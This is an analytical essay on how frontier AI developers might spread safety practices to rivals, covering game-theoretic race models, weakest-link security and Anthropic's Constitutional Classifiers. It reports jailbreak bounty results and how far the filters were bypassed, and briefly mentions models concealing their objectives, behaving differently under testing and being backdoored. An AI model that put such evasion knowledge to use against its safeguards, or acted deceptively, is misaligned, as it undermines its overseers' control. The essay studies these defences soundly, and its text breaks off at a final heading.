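# How AI companies can spread safety practices across the industry when leaders and overseers are imperfect

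## Safety practices in a competitive AI industry

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. A safety practice is anything a developer does regularly to keep its models from doing harm. Frontier developers test models for dangerous skills before release, train them to refuse some requests, watch for abuse by customers, and publish system cards, which are reports on a model's capabilities, tests, risks and safeguards. These practices can require money and staff time, delay releases, or make products worse. People in the field call this burden the safety tax.

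A developer's safety practices cover only its own models. If one company spends months making its model useless to a would-be bioweapon maker, and a competitor sells an equally capable model without that precaution, the bioweapon maker will use the competitor's model. So a developer that cares about safety has to care how its rivals behave, but it has few ways to influence them because it doesn't control them and they compete with it for customers.

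### The companies at the frontier

Three American companies lead the AI industry at the end of 2026: Anthropic, which makes Claude; OpenAI, which makes the GPT models; and Google, whose Google DeepMind laboratory makes Gemini. They are close together. All three released new flagship models within ten days in November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). That month, Claude Fable 5.2 displaced Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at the top of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent score that both companies cite, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Because the lead can change within a week, a company that spends three extra weeks on testing risks falling behind.

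Meta and SpaceXAI (often still called xAI) also train large models, and *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) covered new releases from both in July. Two Chinese companies, Alibaba and Baidu, have new models too. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max during the November rush. Baidu published its model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Anyone who has the weights can run the model privately and alter it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that governments initiated after the 2023 AI Safety Summit, concludes that there are fundamental limits to how well a developer can safeguard such a model.

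### Who bears the risk

Many AI developers name the dangers themselves in a frontier safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Bengio and colleagues compare twelve of these frameworks, none from a Chinese developer. Eleven cover biological or chemical weapons, and nearly all cover cyberattacks. They are less consistent on loss of control, meaning AI systems that act outside anyone's control. xAI and the South Korean company Naver list it by name. Google lists misalignment (a model pursuing aims its makers did not intend), OpenAI and Anthropic list the related danger of AI that automates AI research, and Meta's framework covers only weapons and cyberattacks.

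Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October before selling shares to the public, contains similar warnings throughout. Anthropic told investors that autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". Nolan (2026) highlights this passage in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

Most of that harm, such as the effects of a pandemic or a failed power grid, would fall on people who have no dealings with the company. Economists call this kind of cost an externality. It falls on people outside the deal between buyer and seller, so the agreed price leaves it out. In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) argues that the prospectus leaves out such costs too. About 30% of it covers risks, but by his reading it mentions each harm only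 insofar as the harm might become a cost to Anthropic. Chakravorti, a business dean at Tufts University, is promoting his own register of AI harms, and his examples (a Dutch fraud algorithm that flagged innocent people, a Kenyan worker labelling toxic content) are very different from bioweapons. But the same problem applies to both, and it gets worse as the harm to outsiders grows.

For example, suppose a safeguard costs $300 million and cuts the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by one in ten thousand. It saves the world $1 billion on average, so it is well worth buying. But the developer's shareholders can't lose more than the company is worth. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the November share sale valued Anthropic at $1.3 trillion. At that value, the safeguard saves shareholders at most $130 million on average, even if courts trace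 the disaster to the company and take everything it has, so shareholders who considered only money would skip it.

Insurance normally encourages safety because insurers, who would have to pay for a disaster, charge careless clients more, but this may not work for catastrophic AI risks. Anthropic concedes in its IPO prospectus that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The market gives no signal about the risk of human extinction, because Anthropic's stock and bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone, as the blogger thezvi points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

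Carelessness still costs a developer money through lawsuits, lost customers and angry regulators. This gives the developer a commercial reason to prevent smaller accidents, but not enough incentive to prevent large ones.

### One test, from practice to law

People discussing AI safety use the words practice, norm, commitment, standard and law loosely, and can easily mistake a weak form of a rule for a strong one. Pre-release testing for dangerous capabilities exists, at least in part, in all five forms.

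In pre-release safety testing, a company's staff or hired experts probe a model to see whether it could, for example, help a novice with a cyberattack. They use fixed sets of questions and red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker and adapt as they go. In 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, several developers added safeguards as a precaution because they could not rule out that a new model had crossed a danger threshold. But if testing is only a company's practice, the company can drop it next time without telling anyone.

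A norm exists when others in the industry expect a company to run the test and to explain itself if it doesn't. Norms are unwritten, which makes them hard to observe. One probable sign of a norm came in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI initially limited its GPT-5.6 model to "trusted partners". Hiscott and colleagues report that it did so because the US government had asked for time to assess the model's capabilities. It is unclear whether OpenAI agreed because testing had become expected or because it is unwise to refuse the government.

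In a voluntary commitment, a company states in advance what it will do. OpenAI's framework calls for halting further development if a model reaches the "Critical" level, until specified safeguards are in place. Meta's framework sets one level at which the company will not release a model and a higher one at which it will stop development. Anthropic's equivalent is its Responsible Scaling Policy, rewritten in February 2026. A commitment is unilateral if the company will keep it whatever its competitors do, and conditional if it applies only when others make or keep the same promise. Anthropic now has both kinds. On thezvi's reading of the prospectus, it will let outside evaluators work inside the company regardless of what its rivals do, but will slow its development only if the whole industry does. Neither kind of promise by itself allows anyone to fine a company for breaking it, and Bengio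 and colleagues cite a study that found companies had fulfilled earlier voluntary commitments unevenly.

A technical standard would specify how to run the test, so that "we tested for bioweapons risk" means the same thing at different companies. Of the forms capability testing can take, this is the least developed. The outcome of red-teaming depends on who is on the team, what instructions they get, how many rounds of attack they try and which tools the model can use. AI frameworks typically lack the explicit numerical risk thresholds used in aviation and nuclear power, and there is no standardised outside audit. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested and behave differently, which a written standard cannot fix.

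Law adds a penalty and applies to companies that never volunteered. The EU AI Act, in force since 2024, places safety duties on the makers of general-purpose models, and a 2025 Code of Practice guides the makers of the most advanced ones in meeting those duties, including by evaluating their models. California's SB 53 works less directly, by setting transparency rules for companies' safety frameworks and for incident reports. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues thought it was too early to assess how these laws had affected actual risk. The five forms need not arrive in order. Legislators have begun to require testing and disclosure before testing methods are settled, so a company could comply with the law using a poor test.

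### Karnofsky's three routes to influence

In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview recorded in July 2025, Holden Karnofsky, who advises Anthropic on preparing for risks from advanced AI, describes how one developer can change what others do. He disagrees with the common view that every AI company would like to slow down but none dares go first. He thinks too many of them don't believe in the risks or don't mind them, and that if Anthropic dropped out, they would be delighted and would find it easier to recruit. The methods he proposes therefore have to work on rivals who do not share Anthropic's worries.

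One way to spread safety practices is to develop measures that reduce risk and then engineer them to be cheap. His example is Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's defence against jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training). He said that getting them to work at all took a good amount of effort, and that making them easy for other companies to adopt takes more. A rival that cares little about the risk of bioweapons might still install a filter that costs it almost nothing.

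A developer can also compete on responsibility in general, which Karnofsky calls a race to the top. If the careful company gets the better recruits, its rivals have to become more careful to compete for them, and they may come up with measures the first company never thought of. This works only if recruits can tell a careful company from a careless one and enough of them choose employers on that basis.

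The remaining route is to inform the world. A company with powerful and popular models can observe how they behave in tests and how people use them, and publish its findings. For instance, Anthropic built a system called Clio to report trends in the use of Claude while protecting customers' privacy. Legislators and scientists can use such evidence even if no other developer publishes any.

Karnofsky includes public policy in these routes, since a government can more easily require a measure that one company has already tried. He doesn't think the routes are enough by themselves, and said he saw no way to reach a really low level of risk without government policy playing an important role.

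Karnofsky has a large personal interest in Anthropic. He works there and is married to its president and co-founder, Daniela Amodei. More than a year before the company went public, Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him, put the family's stake in the tens and conceivably the hundreds of millions of dollars. Karnofsky called the concern about his judgement "totally legitimate" and said people shouldn't trust him in general.

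This conflict of interest matters most for the premise that a company has to stay at the frontier to do this work well, because the same premise justifies Anthropic's growth. The premise seems strongest for informing the world, since outsiders cannot observe Claude in use the way Anthropic can. It is weaker for developing cheap safeguards, which universities and nonprofits can also do, though they would struggle to show that the safeguards work on a product with millions of users. Critics also say that Anthropic's presence at the frontier speeds up the race and cancels some or all of the good it does. Karnofsky replies that the other companies would race anyway, so his defense depends heavily on whether he has judged them correctly.

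### The people who keep the promises

If one of these routes works and a rival adopts the practice, both that company and Anthropic still have to keep it going once it becomes expensive. Founders, directors, trustees and, from outside, government officials decide whether that happens, and they have interests of their own and limited knowledge.

Developers may be losing knowledge of their own models. Anthropic told investors that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research. It also said that models have become better at concealing their objectives, and that it may therefore become less able to measure how well aligned they are, as Nolan reports. Officials know even less. Bengio and colleagues find that policymakers have limited access to information about how developers test and monitor their systems.

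Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees without a financial stake, generally elects a majority of the board, but the founders hold 50.1% of the vote on general matters. A Los Angeles Times columnist writes in *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) that investors will need faith that the seven founders will always do right by humanity.

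Government is not a neutral overseer either. In February 2026, President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The company had refused to allow every lawful use of its models, objecting to mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A federal district court ruled in August that the government had retaliated against the company, but a divided appeals panel upheld the label in September. Whoever turns out to be right, the officials who might oversee Anthropic's safety belong to a government that wanted fewer limits on the company's models and is fighting the company in court.

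Even critics of AI companies have ties that can discourage them from speaking publicly. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety signed a public statement in November 2026 that called Anthropic unsafe. In a post that Hashim and colleagues quote, he said numerous AI safety groups agreed in private but felt unable to sign without risking relationships or future funding. His claim is hard to check because he did not name the groups in the post.

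Karnofsky advises against looking for one thing that makes a company trustworthy. He warns that relying on a governance body to keep a company good, or on a safety policy as an ironclad promise, is "setting yourself up for disappointment". He described Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust as an ongoing experiment and said he had become less hopeful about unusual corporate structures. He suggests judging a company by its whole record, giving more weight to its decisions than to its statements and comparing it with other companies that are trying to succeed. The alternative he offers is to trust no AI company at all, which he thinks would not stop people from doing useful safety work.

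Wiblin objected that outsiders often lack the information to tell whether a decision was reasonable. Karnofsky agreed that forming a view is hard, but he thinks the news alone provides plenty of information. He says he also has the advantage of knowing Anthropic's founders extremely well.

Karnofsky's advice was also convenient. Much of his job at the time was to work out what Anthropic should revise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, and a company about to change a promise benefits if people care less about any single promise. That doesn't make him wrong, but an outsider can compare a written pledge with what the company later did, which isn't possible with a general impression. Someone who follows his advice should put the pledges into the record along with everything else, and note which ones the company changed, when, and what it would have given up by keeping them.

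## When a competitor will adopt a practice, and what partial adoption achieves

A rival that doesn't share Anthropic's worries will still adopt a safety practice if adopting it pays. As a rule of thumb, a developer adopts a practice when

private benefit + expected penalty for refusing > cost.

The private benefit is whatever the practice earns the developer itself, such as sales to customers who want a safer product. The expected penalty is the chance that refusing leads to a loss (a lawsuit, a fine, staff who quit) multiplied by the size of that loss. The cost is the safety tax. Harm to outsiders that the practice would prevent doesn't count unless someone makes the developer pay for it.

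Suppose a filter that blocks questions about making pathogens costs a company $20 million a year and wins it $5 million of business from cautious customers. Refusing to install the filter carries a 10% chance of a $100 million loss, or $10 million on average. The filter is therefore worth $15 million to the company, less than it costs, so the company refuses. Any one of three changes would reverse that decision. Engineers could cut the cost to $12 million, customers could offer $11 million of business, or a legislature could raise the chance of the loss to 16%.

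The numbers are invented and the rule is only an illustration. Nobody inside a company has such precise figures, and some of the people who run AI companies care about preventing harm for its own sake. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) mostly assume that companies seek only profit, but they warn that this assumption can become self-fulfilling. All three worked at OpenAI at the time.

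The paper also discusses why drug companies don't race to the bottom on safety, even though they gain a lot from reaching the market early. Its most plausible explanation is that regulators, courts and customers already penalize them for failures. These pressures are weaker in AI. Buyers can't judge how safe a complex model is, regulators struggle to, and a company can move to another country if it dislikes the rules.

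The rule leaves out one important thing. In a race, the cost of a delay depends on whether rivals delay too.

### Three kinds of rival

Imagine two companies, A and B, that each choose to be careful or to race. In the tables below, the first number in each cell is how good the outcome is for A and the second is how good it is for B.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each company does better by racing no matter what the other does, but if both race, both end up worse off than if they had both been careful.

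| Prisoner's dilemma | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If AI company B is careful, its competitor A gets 4 by racing and 3 by being careful. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by being careful. A does better by racing in either case, and so does B. Both therefore race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by being careful, so both would welcome a rule that required them both to be careful.

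An assurance game differs only in the top left cell. Here each company likes a careful industry better than it likes winning alone.

| Assurance game | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 5, 5 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now A does better by being careful if B is careful (5 against 4) and by racing if B races (1 against 0). Both companies will be careful without anyone punishing them if each is confident enough that the other will be. A promise that takes effect only when the rival makes the same one might give them that confidence.

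In the last game, A has the same preferences as in the assurance game, but B is a committed racer.

| Committed racer | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 5, 1 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 3 |

B races whatever A does, as in the prisoner's dilemma, but it also prefers a race between the two (3) to a careful industry (1), so it has no reason to sign an agreement. If A drops out of the race, B's payoff rises from 3 to 4. Reassuring B therefore achieves nothing, but a penalty for racing still works. In this table, any penalty above 3 makes B careful, and then A wants to be careful too.

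### Is the AI race a coordination failure?

Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that the AI race is mostly against competitors who are committed to racing. He expects that if everyone who thinks AI is very dangerous stayed away from AI companies, progress would slow slightly because the industry would lose some talent, but the remaining companies would take the investment and carry on. He would like AI to move more slowly, but he thinks slowing it this way would do more harm than good.

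Karnofsky argues that the moral reasoning about littering doesn't apply here. With littering, it makes sense to ask what would happen if everyone who thinks like you did the same, because their choices are correlated with yours. But he says his choice isn't correlated with the choices of people who dismiss the risk. He compares his situation to fighting off tigers in the wilderness, which isn't defecting in a prisoner's dilemma.

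Wiblin suggested that the coordination story was truer in 2019, when the field had few serious companies and their leaders were fairly anxious. Karnofsky partly agreed, but he doubts that a withdrawal would have slowed AI very much even then, and he thinks people would have made little use of the extra time. Wiblin also suggested that today's leaders may be more worried in private than in public. Karnofsky replied that he hears what many of the big players say in different settings. He said he would be embarrassed if everyone secretly wanted a slowdown, and very surprised if this were true of Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg or the people building AI in China.

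That is testimony from one well-placed man with a stake in the answer. An outsider can't check it by watching companies race, because a company racing out of fear looks the same as one racing out of enthusiasm. A better test is whether a company accepts a binding limit when its rivals accept the same one. A company caught in a prisoner's dilemma would accept the limit, unlike one that wants to race anyway.

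Even if Karnofsky is right about the rivals, it is not obvious that a worried company should respond by racing. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues in *Won’t the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent* that a company that believes it has to race because others are racing should be begging world leaders to stop everyone. The page accuses Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of responding much more mildly. He has put the chance of a catastrophe for civilisation at 10 to 25%, yet he told Congress to think of AI models as powerful machines like cars or aeroplanes, useful but lethal if designed badly.

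This objection applies equally whether competitors are committed to racing or caught in a prisoner's dilemma, because governments can penalise companies that would never agree to slow down. Karnofsky accepts much of it. He says that if everyone thought as he does, the world would probably pause AI development until developers could make a really strong case for safety, and that he tells people this constantly, to little effect. But he is giving an employee's opinion, not making a request to governments on Anthropic's behalf, so the objection still applies to the company unless its lobbying matches what he says. Governments may also refuse such a request. When a strong Chinese model came out in July 2026, the White House adviser David Sacks argued that the United States could not risk slowing AI development with excessive regulation, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US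 Faster Than Before*.

Karnofsky's thought experiment also partly supports the critics who say Anthropic speeds up the race. He expects AI to move a little faster because people like him work on it, but he and the critics disagree about how much faster and whether the safety work makes up for it.

### Why companies that fear disaster still cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows mathematically how an extra competitor could add to the danger. In its model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

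Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind which team succeeds, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth se to the team, so its expected gain is seε/μ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster, so its expected loss is ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, at s = μ/(en). The chance of disaster is then 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least as large as en.

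For example, if μ is 1.5 and e is 1, the chance of disaster is 25% with two teams and 70% with five. If the five teams become less hostile, so that e falls to 0.5, the chance drops to 40%.

In this version of the model, the critics are right that each new team adds danger once there is any danger at all. But the model assumes that the newcomer is just like the others, so it leaves out a company that takes more precautions than its rivals or gives them safeguards that are easy to adopt, as Anthropic claims to do. And when teams know their own capability but not their rivals', extra teams can sometimes reduce the risk, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to beat many rivals.

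More surprisingly, the race is more dangerous when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. With two teams and the same values of μ and e, the chance of disaster is 25% if neither team knows either capability, 50% if each knows only its own, and 52% if both know both. When capabilities are public, the leading team's safety level is its lead over the runner-up divided by e, up to total safety. A leader with a rival close behind therefore takes few precautions. Today's frontier developers publish test scores with their models and often swap places at the top, so they are probably closest to this case.

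The teams in the model understand the risk perfectly and still cut corners. This weakens any argument that a racing company must be indifferent to disaster. The model also simplifies a great deal. It has one finish line and one winner, whereas Askell and colleagues point out that AI companies may be in a perpetual race to stay ahead.

Askell and colleagues set out what would make cooperation more likely. In their analysis, a company weighs each outcome using p, its estimate of the probability that its rival will be careful. In the assurance game above, being careful is worth 5p to A, and racing is worth 4p + (1 − p), so being careful is better when p is more than one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, being careful is worth 3p and racing is worth 3p + 1, so racing is better however much A trusts its rival.

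Their five conditions for cooperation correspond to the five quantities in this comparison:

- High trust: A thinks B is likely to be careful (a higher p).
- Shared upside: A gains more when both are careful (the 5).
- Low exposure: A loses less if it is careful and B races (the 0).
- Low advantage: A gains less by racing while B is careful (the 4).
- Shared downside: A suffers more if both race (the 1).

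Low exposure is the condition a company can do most to achieve on its own, because cheap safety measures reduce what a careful company loses to a reckless one. If A's payoff for being careful alone rises from 0 to 0.5, being careful is worthwhile for A when it thinks B is at least one-third likely to be careful, down from one-half.

Trust can also grow over repeated dealings, because each company can retaliate later if the other cheats. Askell and colleagues caution that very rapid AI progress would make the race more like a single round, with less time to build trust. They recommend that companies be open about their intentions and actions so that others can trust them. This advice is in tension with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that openness about capabilities adds danger. A company could in principle publish its precautions and keep its progress secret, but a system card reports both.

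### Theft, sabotage and the value of partial adoption

If these methods persuade only some developers, how much the world benefits depends on the practice. Karnofsky illustrates this with two security problems. A hostile state might steal a model's weights and run the model itself, or it might sabotage a model by planting a backdoor, a hidden flaw that lets the attacker control its behavior.

Karnofsky imagines ten companies with similarly capable models. If three of them become impossible to steal from, a state that wants a model can steal one from the other seven, so the world is hardly safer. Protection against theft is therefore a weakest-link practice, which does little until nearly every developer has adopted it. Protection against sabotage is an additive practice, because each developer that adopts it adds to the benefit. Even if an attacker has corrupted seven of the ten models, having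 three that work as they should is still very valuable.

In an invented example, an attacker targets all ten developers in an industry independently, with a 50% chance of success against each unprotected developer and a 5% chance against each protected one. If k developers have protection, the chance that the attacker steals at least one model is 1 − 0.95^k × 0.5^(10−k). If the attacker is trying to sabotage models instead, an average of 0.95k + 0.5(10 − k) developers escape.

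| Developers with protection | Chance that at least one model is stolen | Average number of developers that escape sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 5 |
| 7 | 91.3% | 8.15 |
| 9 | 68.5% | 9.05 |
| 10 | 40.1% | 9.5 |

When seven of ten developers adopt the practice, they achieve 70% of the benefit of full adoption against sabotage, but only about 14% of the possible reduction in theft risk. Adoption by the tenth developer alone cuts the risk of theft by 28 percentage points.

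Protection against sabotage also does better under the adoption rule. Karnofsky points out that a company that can prove its model has no backdoor can tell customers to buy from it instead of from a rival that can't. The company may even benefit most when few others have adopted the practice.

The contrast is less sharp in real life. If one company's model is far better than the rest, protecting it alone forces a thief to settle for a worse one. And a single sabotaged model could be a disaster if an army depends on it, no matter how many other models are sound.

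Wiblin's main doubt about Anthropic's strategy was that most of what matters may depend on how the least careful company behaves. Someone who wants to make a bioweapon, for example, will turn to that company. A reckless company might also build the most capable model and lose control of it, leaving the careful companies with nothing strong enough to fight back.

Karnofsky replied that the side with most of the resources usually wins. Criminals ignore rules that bind the police, yet most countries have reasonable law and order. He imagines the three leading companies taking decent precautions, a second group somewhat behind them taking fewer, and a few irresponsible developers taking none. The well-behaved AI systems would then run most of the economy and help detect and stop the others. He thinks this would more likely than not end well, though he accepts that, in theory, a small attacker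 with bioweapons might beat a large defence.

Karnofsky's argument assumes that reckless developers are behind more careful ones, and he said it would be a problem if they weren't. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies gives reasons to doubt that they would be behind. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests for years, and Boeing's management downplayed a known flaw in the 737 MAX before two crashes killed 346 people. Both are still among the largest companies in their industries. If Anyone Builds It also argues that no team using anything like today's methods could build a superintelligence without a catastrophe. If that is true, spreading a few good practices from company to company would achieve almost nothing. Karnofsky says he has tried hard to understand this view and failed.

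### How far behind the other developers are

Measurements can partly settle whether the least careful developers trail the leaders. The most useful figures are for open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter.

On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind the best closed models, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka measured each lag from the first day a publicly available closed model had matched the open model's score on an index of general ability. Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights in November, and the gap has grown by a day each day since then. Companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, in which case the true lag is longer.

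Other estimates are similar but don't show a steady trend. *Open-weight models*, the research group Epoch AI's summary page of its findings, puts the average lag at around three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

The lag seems to be longer for cyberattacks. In July 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months for most of 2025 (The Decoder, *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*). In October, Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months. It also found that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into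 working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users received the update.

Not everyone can run these models. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 takes up about 1.5 terabytes, and one recommended setup uses 64 or more specialised chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. A government or a well-funded criminal group could run it, but a lone amateur at home couldn't.

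For weakest-link practices, agreement among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google is not enough. Even if all three block help with bioweapons perfectly, someone who wants that help may only have to wait a few months for an open-weight model of similar ability and then remove its safeguards. AISI regards the wait as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to fix weaknesses. Open-weight models also make theft protection less valuable, because a thief gains only the abilities that the best open-weight model lacks. Protection against sabotage keeps most of its value, because customers of the three leaders still get models they can rely on.

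The missing developers, which include American companies such as Amazon as well as Chinese ones, will be hard to bring in. A closed developer can run a filter on its own servers, which may cost very little. A company that publishes its weights can't make users keep the filter on, so to adopt the practice fully it would have to stop publishing them. It would then lose what makes its models attractive to many customers, which under the adoption rule is a stronger reason not to adopt the practice than the price of a filter.

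## Making safety measures cheap enough to copy

A developer that wants its rivals to install a filter can lower the filter's cost, though it has little influence over the rivals' customers or legal risks. Under the plan Karnofsky described to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic does the hard work first so that the measure is cheap for rivals. Engineers build a prototype, fix the harm it does to the product and cut its running cost. The company then publishes the method, and rivals adopt it.

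Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are a good test of the plan because the company has taken them through the first four steps and published figures along the way. It developed them under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which at the time let it release a model with dangerous knowledge only if safeguards reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

### How the classifiers work

A classifier here is an AI model that reads text and scores how likely it is to be harmful. Anthropic runs classifiers alongside Claude, and the system blocks the exchange if a score passes a set threshold. This is separate from refusal training, which teaches Claude itself to decline.

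The "constitution" is a list of rules, in ordinary language, about what users may and may not get. In an example from Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the rules permit recipes for mustard but forbid recipes for mustard gas. Engineers give the rules to a model that has had no refusal training, and it writes examples of permitted and forbidden requests and answers. They reword and translate these examples to add variety, then train the classifiers on them. If a new danger appears, the company can edit the rules and generate new examples.

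*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with two classifiers. One checks the user's request. The other scores Claude's answer after each new token (a word or part of a word), so it can cut off a reply halfway through.

### A prototype that refused 44% of requests

The prototype was hard to break. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets detailed answers to nearly every question in a field. About 183 actively took part, and together they spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Nobody got the prototype to answer all ten, even with half the detail an unguarded model would give. Anthropic traced one apparent success to a bug that let the system send up to 128 more tokens after the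 classifier had flagged the text.

But the prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. No company could sell that.

Karnofsky (2024) argued in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* that companies should develop risk management the way they develop products, by releasing something imperfect and improving it in use. Anthropic did roughly this with the classifiers, except that it tested the imperfect version on paid attackers instead of customers. It then added topics to the permitted list, made the training examples more varied, reset the thresholds and built the classifiers from a smaller model.

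Sharma and colleagues tested the repaired classifiers with automated jailbreaks about chemical weapons. The classifiers cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 86% to under 5%. They also raised the share of conversations refused by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. The extra refusals come to about 19 in a sample of 5,000 conversations, which Anthropic says is too few to distinguish from chance.

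Those refusal figures are for a filter that covers only chemical weapons. When the researchers applied the same improvements to the prototype's longer list of weapons, the system refused about 1.74% of traffic. People asking innocent chemistry questions also triggered the filter more often than everyone else.

In February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a version of the safeguard designed to block questions about chemical weapons. Over a week, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Four of them got answers to all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic points out that an automatic grader told participants whether each answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to find that out in a laboratory.

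### Cutting the running cost

By early 2025 the filter was usable but expensive. Its 23.7% overhead would add $237 million a year for a company that spends $1 billion a year running its models. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic reduced that overhead.

Some attackers had got past Anthropic's separate classifiers for requests and answers, because an answer can look harmless when it is checked without the request. Anthropic replaced the pair with one "exchange classifier" that checks the two together. This more than halved the rate of serious breaches but cost 50% more to run. The researchers then added a smaller classifier to screen all traffic first, so that only about a tenth of it reached the more expensive one.

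The largest saving came from replacing that small classifier with a linear probe. While Claude writes, it produces long lists of internal numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

z = w · a + b

Here a is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, b is a constant and z is the harmfulness score. Because Claude computes the activations anyway, the probe adds almost no computation. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a probe on the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models, needs about 377,000 operations per token, while running the 4-billion-parameter version as a separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

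In the final system, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a full classifier. The system then bases its decision on that traffic on a weighted average of the two scores, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe's and 0.45 on the classifier's.

| System | Running cost (older design = 100) | Serious breaches per million attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older two-classifier design | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
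| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier in front | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe in front | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The paper's headline 40-fold saving is relative to the exchange classifier, the most expensive system in the table. The saving relative to the older design is about 29-fold, which is still large. In its summary of the work, Anthropic puts the added computing at roughly 1%, or $10 million for the company in the example above. That figure is for Claude Opus 4, while the 23.7% was for a smaller Claude model, and the same filter adds a smaller percentage to the cost of a more expensive model. The fall from 23.7% to 1% may therefore somewhat overstate the engineering gain.

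Anthropic reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but most of it seems to come from new thresholds or a different way of measuring. When Cunningham and colleagues measured their own build of the older design, it refused only 0.073% of traffic. The probe system also refuses slightly more than the two designs just before it.

The evidence on robustness is even weaker. In 198,000 attempts on the final system, testers found one serious breach, defined as a technique that got more than five of eight weapons questions answered in at least half the detail of an unguarded model. If the final system were no better than the older design, they would find 3.7 on average, and would find one or none about 12% of the time. Nobody has reported a universal jailbreak against the final system. Nobody found one against the version with a small classifier in front during the bounty programme either,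 but experts outside the programme later found some, with a lot of effort and automated tools.

Getting past the filter also tends to make the model's answers less accurate. Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% on a set of hard science questions, but only 32.3% with one known evasion technique and 49% with another. An attacker who gets past the filter may therefore get an unreliable recipe for a weapon.

Anthropic's own staff produced all these results, though they had outside testers, including the British and American governments' AI institutes. The 2026 paper gives the formulas and settings for the probe, while the 2025 paper leaves out some details for security. A rival can't install Anthropic's probe on its own model, because the probe was trained on Claude's activations. The rival would have to train its own, which takes some expertise and a good set of examples.

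### Did OpenAI copy the idea?

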